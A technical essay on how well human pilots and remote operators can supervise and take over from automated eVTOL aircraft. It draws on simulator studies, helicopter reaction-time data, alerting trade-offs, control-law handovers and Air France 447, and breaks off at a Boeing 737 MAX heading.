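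The best evidence for eVTOLs concerns where pilots look. In *Characterizing the Pilot Experience during Motion-Simulated eVTOL Approaches*, Monk, Feary and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of ten experienced pilots in a NASA motion simulator. Each pilot flew at least 45 approaches with different levels of help in slowing to a hover, ranging from slowing the aircraft by hand to having it slow itself and fly to a fixed hover point.

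More automation made the approaches easier and the landings more accurate. It also increased pilots' attention to the cockpit displays on final approach by 9 to 14%, partly because the map now showed a circle where the aircraft would stop. In scenarios with conflicting traffic, looking away from the windows made pilots more likely to come too close to another aircraft. Pilots hardly used the chin windows, which showed the ground ahead and below. Monk and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to close calls with traffic on the landing zone.

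All ten pilots preferred the highest level of automation, but the feature they liked best also drew their eyes inside the cockpit. Pilots' approval is therefore poor evidence that they will notice something unexpected. Training may help, since the test pilots in the group turned to the front windows much earlier in the approach than the operational pilots did.

Volunteers supervising a simplified autopilot also reacted more slowly after longer waits in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026). The 12 volunteers each supervised the autopilot for about 90 minutes. It changed a flight parameter after waits of 8 to 92 seconds, and they judged whether each change followed a rule. They gave no answer in about 10% of trials, though some of these may have been failures to work out the answer rather than failures to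 notice the change. The supervisor of a mature aircraft might wait far longer, perhaps months, for a serious error.

Wang and colleagues compared remote monitoring of ground vehicles and drones. Eighteen participants watched simulated vehicles on three large screens while up to three other vehicles converged on each one. Participants rated their situation awareness lower for the drone, where a threat could also come from above or below. With cameras alone, the average score was 16.0 for the drone and 21.3 for the ground vehicle. When a vest that vibrated in the direction of each threat replaced the camera images, the drone score rose to 21.5.

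These scores measure how aware people felt, which tends to follow confidence more closely than accuracy. A tone also announced the start of each encounter, so participants never had to notice unprompted that something was wrong. The vest is similarly limited as a safeguard because it can vibrate only for a threat the system has already detected.

Experiments probably overstate how well people would notice failures in service, because researchers need failures often enough to measure the response. In the driving-simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the car silently steered towards a possible collision with a motorcycle in every automated trial. The researchers had told the drivers that the system might misdetect objects and that they would need to intervene. A supervisor who has watched a thousand correct landings has much less reason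 to expect the next one to go wrong.

### Why a learned component is harder to watch than a failed sensor

When a camera fails, its picture disappears. A broken temperature sensor may give an impossible reading or freeze at one value. Simple checks can detect these faults and turn on a warning light.

A neural network that gets a landing pad's position wrong does not set off a fault warning, because nothing has broken. The wrong coordinates can still be within the expected range and change smoothly as the aircraft moves.

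The rest of the flight software can hide the error further. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. She advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously." A learned component's failure is hard to notice if it keeps giving smooth, plausible answers as the image gets worse.

The supervisor also has trouble knowing when to distrust the network. A person expects a camera to have trouble in fog, but the network might fail on a clear day because of an unusual shadow. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* lists people's limited understanding of such software among the problems developers must address. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of how unsafe control actions can arise, traces gaps in operators' understanding of the system to inadequate training.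 Training can close those gaps only if the developer knows what makes the network fail.

The contrast has exceptions. A conventional sensor can also drift and give a believable wrong reading, and a frozen network tends to repeat its mistakes in similar conditions. If the network misreads a particular landing site every sunny morning, the operator can record this and warn the crews, although the first occurrence is still the hardest for a supervisor to catch.

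### An approach to the wrong pad

In a hypothetical case, an eVTOL is due to land on the east pad of a site with two identically marked pads 40 metres apart. Low sun washes out the east pad's marking, and the vision system locks on to the west pad, where a mechanic is working on a parked aircraft. Tall buildings have made the satellite position unreliable, so the software tolerates a 40-metre disagreement between it and the vision system. The network reports high confidence because it has detected a real pad, and the aircraft begins a steady approach to it.

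In *Integrating Vision Systems and STPA for Robust Landing and Take-Off*, Banik, Kim and colleagues (2024) list landing outside the authorised area among the hazards for an uncrewed aircraft. They propose markers with coded patterns, which could identify each pad. But they note that poor light and obstructions can degrade vision systems, so the camera may still fail to read the code.

An onboard pilot and a remote operator would have different clues.

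| | Pilot on board | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| See | Both pads through the front windows; the ground below through chin windows or a belly camera; the planned pad on a map | Whatever the aircraft's cameras send; its calculated position on a map; normal attitude and battery readings; perhaps a camera at the landing site |
| Hear | Radio calls, changes in rotor noise, a passenger's question | Relayed radio calls, a call from staff at the site, any alarm |
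| Feel | Turning, braking and descending, including an unexpected late correction | Nothing from the aircraft, unless a seat or vest reproduces it |

The pilot has the best chance of noticing the error early in the approach. From 500 metres away, the pads are about 4.6 degrees apart, roughly the width of three fingers at arm's length. A pilot who looks outside and knows which pad to expect could tell that the aircraft is heading for the wrong one. The sensation of movement helps only if the software switches pads late and turns sharply, because a smooth approach feels the same whichever pad it leads to.

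Closer to the pad, the pilot may need the belly camera to see it. In the simulator that Monk and colleagues used, the camera picture replaced the map on the same display. In this example, a pilot who switched on the camera would see a pad centred below the aircraft but lose the map that could show it was the wrong pad.

The remote operator's map may not reveal the error. If it uses the position calculated by the vision system, it will show the aircraft approaching the east pad. A box drawn around the pad in the camera picture has a similar weakness if the same network draws it. In both cases the operator appears to have a second piece of evidence, but it contains the original error.

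A fixed camera at the landing site would give a remote operator an independent view, because its picture does not depend on the aircraft's software. It might show the mechanic more clearly than the pilot's windows do. Someone standing beside the pad might notice the approaching aircraft before the pilot or the remote operator does. A pilot on board has more clues, but a remote operator with one independent view may do better than a pilot who watches only the aircraft's own displays.

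### Alerts

Designers can try to make the error more noticeable by having the aircraft compare sources that are unlikely to fail together, such as the vision system and satellite positioning, and sound an alarm when they disagree by more than a set distance. This fails in the mistaken-pad example because the set distance is larger than the gap between the pads. Reducing it would catch the error but would also set off the alarm on many normal approaches.

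False alarms are a bigger problem when errors are rare. Suppose the aircraft chooses the wrong pad once in 10,000 landings, and an alert catches 99% of those errors but also sounds on 1% of correct landings. Over 10,000 landings, it will sound about 101 times, and about 100 of those alarms will be false. It is reasonable for a supervisor to dismiss each alarm, but a supervisor who learns to do so will probably dismiss the real one too. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 landings.

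Neogi and colleagues tried to learn when a pilot wants to be alerted that position sensors disagree during an eVTOL landing. The software adjusted its alert thresholds according to a simulated pilot's responses, and the thresholds settled after about 35 trials. Letting them vary with the phase of flight reduced false alarms. However, their final values depended on their starting values, and a threshold that a pilot prefers may still be too loose to catch a dangerous error.

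Asking somebody to make regular checks does not remove the trade-off. In another project that Neogi and colleagues report, researchers simulated a day of 60 drone delivery flights in which one battery was failing. Every monitoring scheme they tried missed some problems or raised some false alarms. The results depended on who had the information and when they checked it. Under heavy workload, the simulated monitors delayed their checks until it was too late. In real operations, a skipped check usually has no consequences, so nobody notices when skipping checks becomes a habit.

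### Confidence and margins

Another option is to show the supervisor how confident the network is. This is useful only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks were often overconfident. Developers can correct this using test images, but the correction may not hold for images unlike them.

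Even perfect calibration does not show which answers are wrong. If a perfectly calibrated network gives 99.9% confidence on each of 10,000 approaches, about ten of its answers will be wrong, and the supervisor will see the same confidence on those as on the rest. Confidence is more useful when it varies, because a sudden drop can prompt the supervisor to look more closely.

A display could also show how close the aircraft is to the edge of its operational design domain, the declared conditions in which the learned component should work. For example, if developers have approved a vision system for visibility above 800 metres, and visibility is 900 metres and falling, the supervisor has reason to prepare for trouble. Unlike a confidence score, this warning can come from a separate instrument.

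But such a display covers only the conditions that the developer thought to declare and the aircraft can measure. Visibility, wind and speed might all be within limits while the aircraft approaches the wrong one of two similar pads. Supervisors may also stop paying attention to the warning if normal flights often run close to a limit.

### Explanations and work that keeps people involved

Yamac Sagirli and colleagues argue that highly automated aircraft must explain their decisions so that operators understand why an aircraft makes a manoeuvre and do not rely on it too much. EASA's guidance separates the explanations that developers and accident investigators need from "operational" explanations for the people using the system. An investigator can spend days studying which parts of an image influenced a network, but someone supervising an approach needs an explanation they can absorb in a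 second or two.

In the mistaken-pad example, a message such as "pad marking recognised" would be true but would make the wrong choice look more convincing. Bainbridge pointed out that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if other methods are technically better. A simpler aid is to outline the selected pad on the live camera picture and show the assigned pad's name beside it. The operator can then compare the choice with the plan without understanding the network, but must still look at the picture and know which pad is which.

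Designers can instead give supervisors more to do. Ficarella and colleagues found that people react faster when the task frequently calls on them, which supports this idea, but Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored worst when they had other tasks. The extra work should therefore be part of the checking. For instance, before each approach, the software could ask a remote operator to mark the assigned pad on the camera picture without revealing its own choice. If the two choices differed, both the software and the operator would check again. Because the operator answers first, automation bias is less likely to influence the answer.

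This takes some attention on every flight, and the operator will sometimes mark the wrong pad. After several hundred matches, the task may become as mechanical as the plant operator's log. Creating extra failures to keep people alert is also risky, since Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting the system. Giving pilots more manual work can cause problems too. In Monk and colleagues' simulator, approaches with manual deceleration accounted for 69% of the workload and handling ratings that pilots placed in the intolerable range.

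People who always have help spotting problems may also become worse at spotting them alone. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the fall, and finding growths is a different skill from monitoring a flight. But it suggests that pilots need to practice detecting problems separately from flying by hand.

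Simulators can provide some of that practice by presenting errors without warning. US nuclear reactor operators already have to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their licences active, and practise specified abnormal events every year. An eVTOL supervisor could similarly rehearse an approach to the wrong pad, but only if the training designers had included that error.

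## How much time there is to intervene

A supervisor who sees from 500 metres away that an eVTOL is heading for the wrong pad has time to cancel the approach. In the last two metres, the same discovery comes too late. We can write the condition as an inequality:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + link delay < time available

The time available to intervene runs from the start of the error to the last moment when the right command would still save the aircraft. That moment comes before impact because rotors take time to speed up and a falling aircraft needs height in which to stop. The link delay is the time pictures take to reach a remote operator plus the time commands take to travel back, and it is zero for a pilot on board.

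People's reaction times vary, so there is only some probability that a person will intervene in time. If the average reaction time is only just shorter than the time available, many interventions will still come too late.

### Reaction times in helicopter simulators

The most useful measurements come from helicopters. Chappelow and Smith (1999), in *Pilot Intervention Times in Helicopter Emergencies*, timed military and civil pilots in three simulators for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). In most trials, an instructor triggered the failure during routine training, and the pilots did not know they were in an experiment.

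In their definition, detection time runs from the start of the failure to the pilot's first control movement in response. It covers both noticing the failure and deciding what to do, because nobody can observe where one ends and the other begins. Total reaction time also includes the time taken to complete the movement or, for the autopilot faults, to stop the nose rising.

| Failure | Average detection | Average total | Slowest tenth took longer than | Beyond recovery if the pilot does nothing |
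|---|---|---|---|---|
| All engine power lost, Chinook | 1.1 s | 2.3 s | 4.4 s | 3.8 s |
| All engine power lost, Super Puma | 2.2 s | 4.1 s | 4.7 s | 5.4 s |
| Tail rotor control lost, Super Puma | 0.9 s | 2.6 s | 4.7 s | 1.5 s |
| Autopilot pitches the nose up in hover, S-61N | 0.4 s | 1.6 s | 1.8 s | Not given |
| Autopilot pitches the nose up in cruise, S-61N | 1.6 s | 2.2 s | 2.6 s | Not given |

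The average Chinook pilot met the deadline, but the slowest tenth did not. Of 30 attempts with a recorded outcome, four ended in a crash, and in three of those the pilot hesitated or moved the lever back and forth.

The hover result is the best evidence that a person can catch a control fault near the ground. Pilots reacted four times faster in hover than in cruise because they were already concentrating on what the fault disturbed. Two of the 16 hover trials still ended in a crash because the failure began too low for the pilot to recover.

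These pilots had their hands on the controls and knew the drills, so someone who is only watching will probably start responding later. Distraction can also delay a few people much more than most. When a minor electrical fault came just before the power loss in the Super Puma, average detection time barely changed, but the 90th percentile rose from about 3 to 4.8 seconds.

Certification practice at the time commonly allowed a pilot one second to begin responding to an engine failure in cruise, and 0.3 seconds in other phases of flight. The CAA called this "clearly inconsistent with the results". Chappelow and Smith recommended allowing up to three seconds for detection and about six seconds in total when a failure is not immediately obvious.

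### What surprise and startle add

Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden and threatening, such as a loud bang. An aircraft that quietly turns the wrong way may surprise its pilot without startling them much.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, put 20 airline pilots through the same simulated stall twice, once with a warning that it was coming and once without. The pilots took an average of 2.0 seconds to begin responding when they expected the stall and 4.1 seconds when they did not. Sixteen correctly began by lowering the nose when they expected the stall. Only six did so when surprised, although all 20 had practised stall recoveries earlier in the session.

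Some of the extra delay came from the method, since the researchers drew the pilots' eyes away from the instruments just before the surprise stall. All 20 pilots recovered, but they lost about 500 metres of height on average in the surprise stall. An airliner in cruise has enough height for that loss, unlike an eVTOL above a landing pad.

Startle can also impair thinking and dexterity for up to 30 seconds, according to experiments cited by Martin, Murray and Bates (2013) in *Pathological Reactions*. In their own simulator trial, they startled 18 airline pilots on approach, shortly before the pilots had to decide whether to land. Seven performed very poorly, either abandoning the approach on impulse or reacting much too late.

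A newer experiment suggests that having to fly the aircraft makes the impairment last. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, asked 26 pilots to sort spoken numbers into odd and even while flying a simulated light aircraft. After a lightning strike, which the pilots rated the most startling event, their answers slowed only briefly. After an engine failure, a flap fault or shifting cargo, which all needed manual correction, their answers stayed slower for the whole 28 seconds of the test. The extra work of flying probably explains much of this, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of startle, but a supervisor who has to take over faces both at once.

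Some training courses teach pilots to pause and assess the situation before responding to a startling event. Research reported by the trade magazine AirMed&Rescue found that helicopter emergencies such as a tail rotor failure leave no time for this.

### Hover and transition

Suppose, as an illustration, that an eVTOL hovering at 30 metres loses all its lift. Ignoring air resistance, it falls for

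t = √(2h / g)

seconds, where h is the height and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The answer is about 2.5 seconds, and the aircraft hits the ground at 24 metres a second.

The time available to intervene is even shorter, because the aircraft also needs height to stop its fall. If its rotors can produce thrust of one and a half times its weight, stopping takes twice the height it has already fallen. In a fall from 30 metres, full thrust must return within the first 10 metres, or 1.4 seconds. Every average total reaction time in the helicopter trials was longer than that. The time to fall grows only with the square root of height, so hovering four times higher, at 120 metres, doubles the time to impact to about five seconds.

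Most failures take away only part of the lift. If an aircraft loses a quarter of its lift at 30 metres and nothing changes, it hits the ground about five seconds later at 12 metres a second.

In August 2023 a propeller blade came off Vertical Aerospace's VA-1X prototype during a remotely piloted test at Cotswold Airport in England, with nobody on board. The aircraft was at 30 feet, about 9 metres. According to the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigators, vibration from the broken blade tore a motor mounting, and damage to the wiring stopped two other motors. The flight control system kept the aircraft level, but it came down too fast and hit the ground. The remote pilot had more than 4,300 flying hours, three of them on this type (AAIB, 2024). A fall from that height with no lift would have lasted 1.4 seconds.

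An aircraft can lose control as quickly as it can lose lift. If the inner control loop stops correcting the aircraft's attitude, a small tilt can grow by itself. If the tilt doubles every half second, an error of 2 degrees becomes 8 degrees after one second and 64 degrees after two and a half. At 64 degrees, the thrust that held the aircraft up when it was level supports only 44% of its weight. A pilot who notices the tilt at 8 degrees has 1.5 seconds before it reaches 64 degrees.

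Aerospace Testing International, another trade magazine, notes that losing one of several motors can also upset pitch, roll and yaw at once, and that a pilot needs stabilising software to cope.

During transition, the aircraft's slow response adds to the pilot's reaction time. *Evaluation of Novel eVTOL Aircraft Automation Concepts* (Feary, Kaneshige and colleagues) describes a NASA design with eight lifting rotors and a rear propeller. Above about 60 knots, the propeller and control surfaces respond fast enough for good handling. Below that speed, the aircraft depends on changing the speed of its lifting rotors, which respond slowly. As it slows and the wing loses lift, it may also start to sink without being commanded to. The pilot has to distinguish this expected sink from a fault, then wait for the rotors to take effect.

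### Cruise and the slow approach

A winged aircraft in cruise has far more time. If it loses power at 450 metres and glides down at 5 metres a second, it reaches the ground after 90 seconds. At a forward speed of 60 metres a second, it covers 5.4 kilometres on the way. A pilot who takes 30 seconds to respond effectively still has a minute left, although fewer landing sites remain in reach as the aircraft descends. This assumes that the aircraft is still controllable, and it doesn't apply to a wingless design such as EHang's.

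An eSTOL aircraft on a slow approach has much less time. Suppose that it can fly at no less than 30 metres a second without blown lift, and approaches at 20 with it. If all the blowing stops, the pilot has to gain 10 metres a second before the wing can carry the weight again. Diving to gain that speed costs at least

(30² − 20²) / 2g ≈ 25 metres

of height, with more needed to level out. Below 25 metres, therefore, even an instant reaction cannot restore normal flight by diving.

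Losing all the motors at once should be very rare, unless they share a power supply or receive the same wrong command from the software. A smaller failure leaves slightly more time. An aircraft that loses 30% of its lift while descending at 2 metres a second, 30 metres above the ground, reaches the ground in about four seconds. If the loss is all on one side, the roll may become dangerous sooner than the descent.

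### Which of the machine's errors leave time

The same test separates the four flying tasks. The figures below are illustrations.

| Task | Example of an error | Time available | What a person could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The forecast misses a 10 m/s headwind for an aircraft that cruises at 60 m/s | Minutes: each planned minute takes 12 seconds longer | Refuse the plan, turn back or divert |
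| Navigation | The aircraft heads for the wrong pad, 500 m away, at an average of 10 m/s | Less than 50 seconds | Cancel the approach |
| Guidance | The software ignores a drone 150 m away, closing at 30 m/s | Less than 5 seconds | Turn away, if already alert and in control |
| Control | A tilt doubles every half second | About 1 or 2 seconds | Usually nothing |

The closing speed in the drone example comes from *The Necessity of a Human Pilot in eVTOL*, which simulated 10,000 encounters between a descending eVTOL and a stray drone. Eighteen ended in a collision. In most of the others, the aircraft passed at a distance, most often 100 to 200 metres. Aerofugia's engineers argue that such encounters call for a pilot's judgement. That may be true, but a drone moving at 30 metres a second covers 100 to 200 metres in roughly three to seven seconds, so the pilot would already have to be looking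 out.

The engineers also propose sorting route deviations by size. Software would handle those below about 50 metres and 10 seconds, and a person would normally step in above 200 metres or 30 seconds. This makes sense in open air, but near a landing site, a 40-metre error counts as small and can still bring the aircraft down on a mechanic.

*The Necessity of a Human Pilot in eVTOL* rates the pilot's chances of handling a control failure higher than the measured times allow. In its example, a motor fails on Aerofugia's eight-motor AE200 and the software does not handle the failure. The pilot must find the right switch on an overhead panel, shut the motor down and steady the aircraft with the stick. The calculation assumes that a pilot under time pressure fails once in a hundred attempts. That might be reasonable in cruise, but the paper also cites windows of 1.0 to 1.5 seconds for some low-altitude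 helicopter emergencies, and reaching for the switch could take that long.

A person can therefore review a route or order a diversion, but usually cannot recover from an inner control loop failure near the ground. But a control fault that causes a slow drift may leave plenty of time, as may almost any fault if the aircraft is high enough. A planning error leaves very little time if nobody discovers it until the aircraft is over its destination with a nearly empty battery. The time to intervene depends on how long before it is too late to correct the error somebody finds it, and slow tasks only give people more chances to do so.

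### When early warning helps

Designers can give people more time to intervene by warning them before a failure. If a motor's temperature shows two minutes in advance that the motor will have to shut down, the pilot can land or gain speed first. The warning also removes the surprise. In the experiment by Landman and colleagues, response times were roughly half as long without surprise.

Human intervention works when a failure has a measurable early sign and the person can do something useful about it, as with overheating, falling visibility or a draining battery. The VA-1X's remote pilot had no such warning before a glued joint in the propeller failed. A learned controller's bad command may also come without warning.

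An alarm is much less useful if it sounds after the failure has started. The Super Puma simulator had an audio warning for low rotor speed, but Chappelow and Smith found no sign that it gave pilots a major advantage. A half-second warning may be long enough for an automatic backup to act, but it is too short to help a person.

Feary and colleagues suggest displays that predict the aircraft's motion, to make up for the delays that come with supervising the aircraft instead of flying it. Such a display can show an overshoot before it happens.

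People can also act on risk before a fault occurs. A supervisor who sees gusts approaching the landing site can keep the aircraft in cruise and avoid hovering. This may be the most a person can do about a fast control failure, and it works only if the aircraft has enough energy to go elsewhere.

### The battery as a deadline

Waiting and diverting use the same energy reserve. For the 2,000 kg eVTOL that needs 120 kilowatts in cruise and 400 in hover, a twenty-minute cruise reserve is 40 kilowatt-hours. If the pad is blocked and the nearest alternative is five minutes away, flying there takes 10 kilowatt-hours and hovering for a minute to land takes almost 7. The remaining 23 kilowatt-hours would allow three and a half minutes of hovering over the blocked pad, after which the aircraft would not have enough energy to fly to the alternative and land.

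The same 23 kilowatt-hours would keep the aircraft circling in wing-borne flight for nearly 12 minutes. A supervisor who doubts that the pad will be clear should therefore hold the aircraft before it transitions to hover, when waiting uses less energy.

The actual deadline is earlier than the one calculated here, because going back through transition also uses energy. If the last 10 kilowatt-hours cannot support a hover, the aircraft can wait over the pad for two minutes instead of three and a half. Low charge might also make the aircraft harder to fly precisely. *Vertical Motion Simulator Handling Qualities Testing of a Piloted eVTOL Vehicle* (Barnes, Suh and Hanson, 2025) set out to test this possibility with pilots in a simulator.

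For a battery-powered eVTOL, the useful number on a supervisor's screen is how long the aircraft can still divert. Remaining flight time alone can seem sufficient even when the last alternative landing site is out of reach. Electra's hybrid EL9 can carry fuel to wait longer in the air.

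## What a pilot on board can take over

A pilot who notices an error in time still needs a control that can correct it. In a light aeroplane, the pilot can take over by switching off the autopilot and moving the control surfaces by hand. An eVTOL pilot cannot control a dozen motors individually, so some software keeps flying the aircraft whatever the pilot takes over. The pilot can therefore correct only errors that arise in the layers above that software.

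### Simplified vehicle operations

The industry calls this division of work simplified vehicle operations. The pilot asks for a speed, height or direction, and software calculates the rotor and control-surface commands that will produce it. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, defines the term by its purpose of reducing the skills and knowledge a pilot needs to fly safely.

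*Stick and rudder not required* (Head, 2020) reports that GAMA divides a pilot's work into 13 skills, from handling the aircraft to making decisions. Today's pilots must be proficient in all of them. Under simplified operations, the aircraft would take over some, and GAMA says the automation must perform each of those more reliably than a comparable pilot.

Carl Dietrich, who chaired GAMA's committee on the subject, told Head that manufacturers have usually let failing automation switch itself off and leave the task to the pilot, who had to be qualified anyway. A pilot who never learned the task cannot take over, so a simplified aircraft needs a second automatic system instead, which Dietrich concedes costs more.

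### One stick for fourteen commands

*Taming the Tilt* (Milz, May and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes controls for a simulated eVTOL with two tilting wings, one behind the other. The software sets eight propellers, two wing angles and four control surfaces, while the pilot uses one stick. Pushing it forward or back changes forward speed, moving it sideways moves or turns the aircraft, twisting it turns the nose in hover, and a switch commands climb or descent.

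The hard part is that pilots want different things from a stick in different phases. In hover, letting go should stop the aircraft. In cruise, letting go should keep it flying at the same speed. Most earlier designs switch between control modes, whereas this one changes a single term in the formula for the commanded forward speed v:

below 10 m/s: dv/dt = k(as − cv)

above 10 m/s: dv/dt = as

Here s is the stick signal, from −1 to 1, a is the greatest acceleration allowed, and k and c are constants. Below 10 metres a second, the term cv acts like a brake. The commanded speed falls to zero when the pilot releases the stick, and settles at 5 metres a second when the pilot holds the signal at 35%. Holding the signal above 70% takes the aircraft from hover into transition.

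The pilot never selects a mode, which removes one source of error. But the effect of letting go of the stick still changes at 10 metres a second. Below that speed the aircraft slows to a stop, and above it the aircraft carries on. Motors in the stick give some warning of the change by pushing the pilot's hand through the transition.

The software also limits speed near the ground by a factor proportional to the square of height. Halfway down the protected zone above a landing site, a full push on the stick produces a quarter of the normal acceleration. This prevents a careless pilot from approaching the pad too fast, but it would also slow a pilot trying to avoid something on it.

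In a computer calculation of the fastest possible flight, the controls lengthened a short mission by about 12%, from 113 seconds to 127. In DLR's motion simulator, people without flying expertise adapted quickly, while trained pilots needed more time to get used to the stick. Milz and colleagues call these findings preliminary. They left out wind, sensor delays and failures, so we can learn from their work how easy the aircraft is to fly in normal operation, but very little about taking over after a failure.

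### Four ways to take over

"Taking over" can mean four different interventions, and each relies on different equipment.

| Intervention | Example | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Change the goal | Divert to another pad | Navigation, guidance, the inner control loop and enough energy |
| Override one command | Stop a descent, or steer off the planned path | The inner control loop, its motion sensors, and logic that puts the pilot's input first |
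| Switch to a simpler conventional control law | Command bank and pitch angles instead of speed over the ground | Flight computers, motion sensors, enough motors, and a pilot who has practised with that law |
| Disconnect the learned component | Remove the camera-based position from navigation | A replacement that is ready to take over, and a switch that removes nothing else |

When the eVTOL's vision system has chosen the wrong one of two pads, the pilot's best choice is to override the path and steer to the correct pad by eye, while the inner control loop keeps the aircraft level. Changing the goal may not help, because the same vision system will guide the aircraft to the new pad. Disconnecting the vision system leaves only an unreliable satellite position, and a simpler control law would only make the aircraft harder to fly.

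If the faulty learned component is in the inner control loop, the first two interventions fail because the pilot's requests still pass through it. The pilot has to switch to a replacement, which must already be running with up-to-date information about the aircraft's motion. Given the reaction times measured in helicopters, a pilot hovering near the ground would often switch too late.

The pilot of an eSTOL aircraft has more fallback options than the pilot of an eVTOL, because a wing supports the aircraft throughout the flight. When the aircraft is fast enough to fly without blown lift, the stick can move the control surfaces through a very simple control law, or even a mechanical linkage, if the designer provides one. A winged eVTOL has a similar option in cruise but loses it as it slows to a hover, and a wingless eVTOL never has it.

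An eSTOL pilot who disconnects a learned controller may need more runway to land. Suppose the controller adjusts the blowing, and disconnecting it raises the approach speed from 20 to 30 metres a second. The ground run grows by a factor of (30/20)², or 2.25, so a landing that needed 150 feet now needs about 340. A pilot approaching a 300-foot barge could disconnect the controller and keep flying, but would then have to land somewhere else.

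### What pilots did in NASA's simulators

NASA tested several versions of simplified control in its Vertical Motion Simulator, a cab that moves inside a tall tower. In the first study, in February 2022, Feary and colleagues compared three control concepts by having six test pilots fly 102 runs in the agency's eight-rotor design. In the least automated concept, the pilot commanded speeds and directions, and in the most automated, the pilot moved a target on a map and the aircraft flew to hover over it.

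More automation did not always make the aircraft easier to position. The target-based version responded so slowly that pilots overcorrected, and the aircraft swung back and forth around the point. Pilots could hover accurately enough only by watching the map, and some said the task was impossible without it.

A 17-knot crosswind caused worse trouble. On approach, some pilots lost control of the aircraft's heading as they turned the nose from the wind towards the landing site. One pilot who met the target said he wasn't sure how he had done it and doubted he could do it again. In wind, the more automated concepts could not make up for the aircraft's lack of control power. In another test, pilots accelerated to 80 knots and then stopped as fast as they could. As the aircraft slowed, one control switched from setting its sideways slip to setting its rate of turn. Pilots still holding that control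 turned the nose without meaning to, which helped push the aircraft off its line.

During the second study, Monk and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes as they slowed to a hover. The 11 pilots, six of them test pilots, flew approaches of 6 and 12 degrees in winds of up to 17 knots with gusts. *Simulator Evaluations of Assistive Hover Automation Concepts* (Lombaerts, Shish and colleagues, 2025) reports that the highest level of help made landings more accurate, shortened the time in the hover and reduced control movements. With the lowest level, pilots landing with a tailwind often overshot the landing area by more than the acceptable limit.

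In the hardest case, a steep approach with a tailwind where the aircraft left cloud at 250 feet, at least half the pilots braked harder than the comfort limit at every level of help. The group was too small for a full statistical analysis. The runs varied wind, visibility and approach angle, so they measure how well pilots fly with working automation.

Experiments with less specialised pilots had similar results. In *Automation and Augmentation on Human Performance in eVTOL Flight*, Emerson, Chaparro Osman and colleagues (2022) had ten aeroplane pilots each spend about two hours in one of two eVTOL simulators. The five with the highly automated aircraft held speed and height almost perfectly from the start. In the other aircraft, power controlled speed in cruise and height in hover. Pilots often adapted to this change too late, lost too much speed and had to accelerate again before reaching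 the pad. This happened on 11 of 15 approaches in their first circuit and 9 of 15 in their fourth.

*Rotary-wing vs. Fixed-wing* (2024) compared 11 helicopter pilots with 28 aeroplane pilots and found that the helicopter pilots, who already know how to hover, also did better with automation. Aviation Today (2022) reported that people with no flying experience improved quickly in two hours but did not reach the trained pilots' level.

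### When the control law changes in the pilot's hands

Few of these experiments tested a handover, the moment when automation gives a task back to a person. A NASA-funded project at Pennsylvania State University tested one in *Piloted Simulation Evaluation of Augmented Control Modes and Mode Reversions*. Horn, Lee and colleagues had a test pilot fly a simulated eVTOL to a precise hover in a 15-knot crosswind, using a stick that commanded speed over the ground. About 20 seconds into the run, the simulator operator switched, without telling the pilot, to a simpler control law in which the stick commanded the aircraft's angle.

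Although the stick had not moved, an angle that would have been correct for a moment was now a continuous command, so the aircraft banked further and sped up. The pilot recovered and met every standard except the time limit for settling. The rating for handling difficulty worsened from 3 to 5 on a ten-point scale, where 1 is best.

On an approach to a heliport, the drawback of the same kind of switch depended on how the controls were arranged. With one arrangement, the switch barely disturbed the aircraft, but the pilot then had to swap what each hand did. With another, each hand kept its job, but the nose pitched up sharply. The pilot preferred the second, partly because pitching up tends to take the aircraft away from the ground. These ratings come from one expert, and a computer stabilised the aircraft even under the simpler control law, so an ordinary pilot facing a real failure would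 probably find the switch harder.

Mode confusion means acting as if the automation were in a different mode from the one it is in. Horn's test pilot noticed the mode change because the aircraft immediately moved oddly. A mode change that has no effect until the pilot next moves the stick would be harder to notice.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a control law that no longer prevented a stall. A stall is a loss of lift that occurs when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

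The aircraft was still flying normally. According to the BEA, France's accident investigators, the crew could have kept it safe by holding a suitable pitch and thrust until the readings returned, which took less than a minute. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, stalled, and fell for more than three minutes while he mostly kept pulling back.

The handover came when the crew had little reliable information. The captain was resting, the speed readings disagreed, and no display showed the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Later the stall warning also misled them. It stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the computers to treat as valid, and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

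The two pilots' sidesticks were not linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. An eVTOL with a single pilot avoids that problem but has no second pilot who might notice a mistake.

Pilots can handle such a handover. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases of lost airspeed readings on similar Airbus aircraft, and the crew kept control in all of them. In the A330, a single sensor problem removed the autopilot and the stall protection together. A better design for an eVTOL would keep the aircraft steady on its remaining sensors and let the pilot take over later.

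### The Boeing 737 MAX

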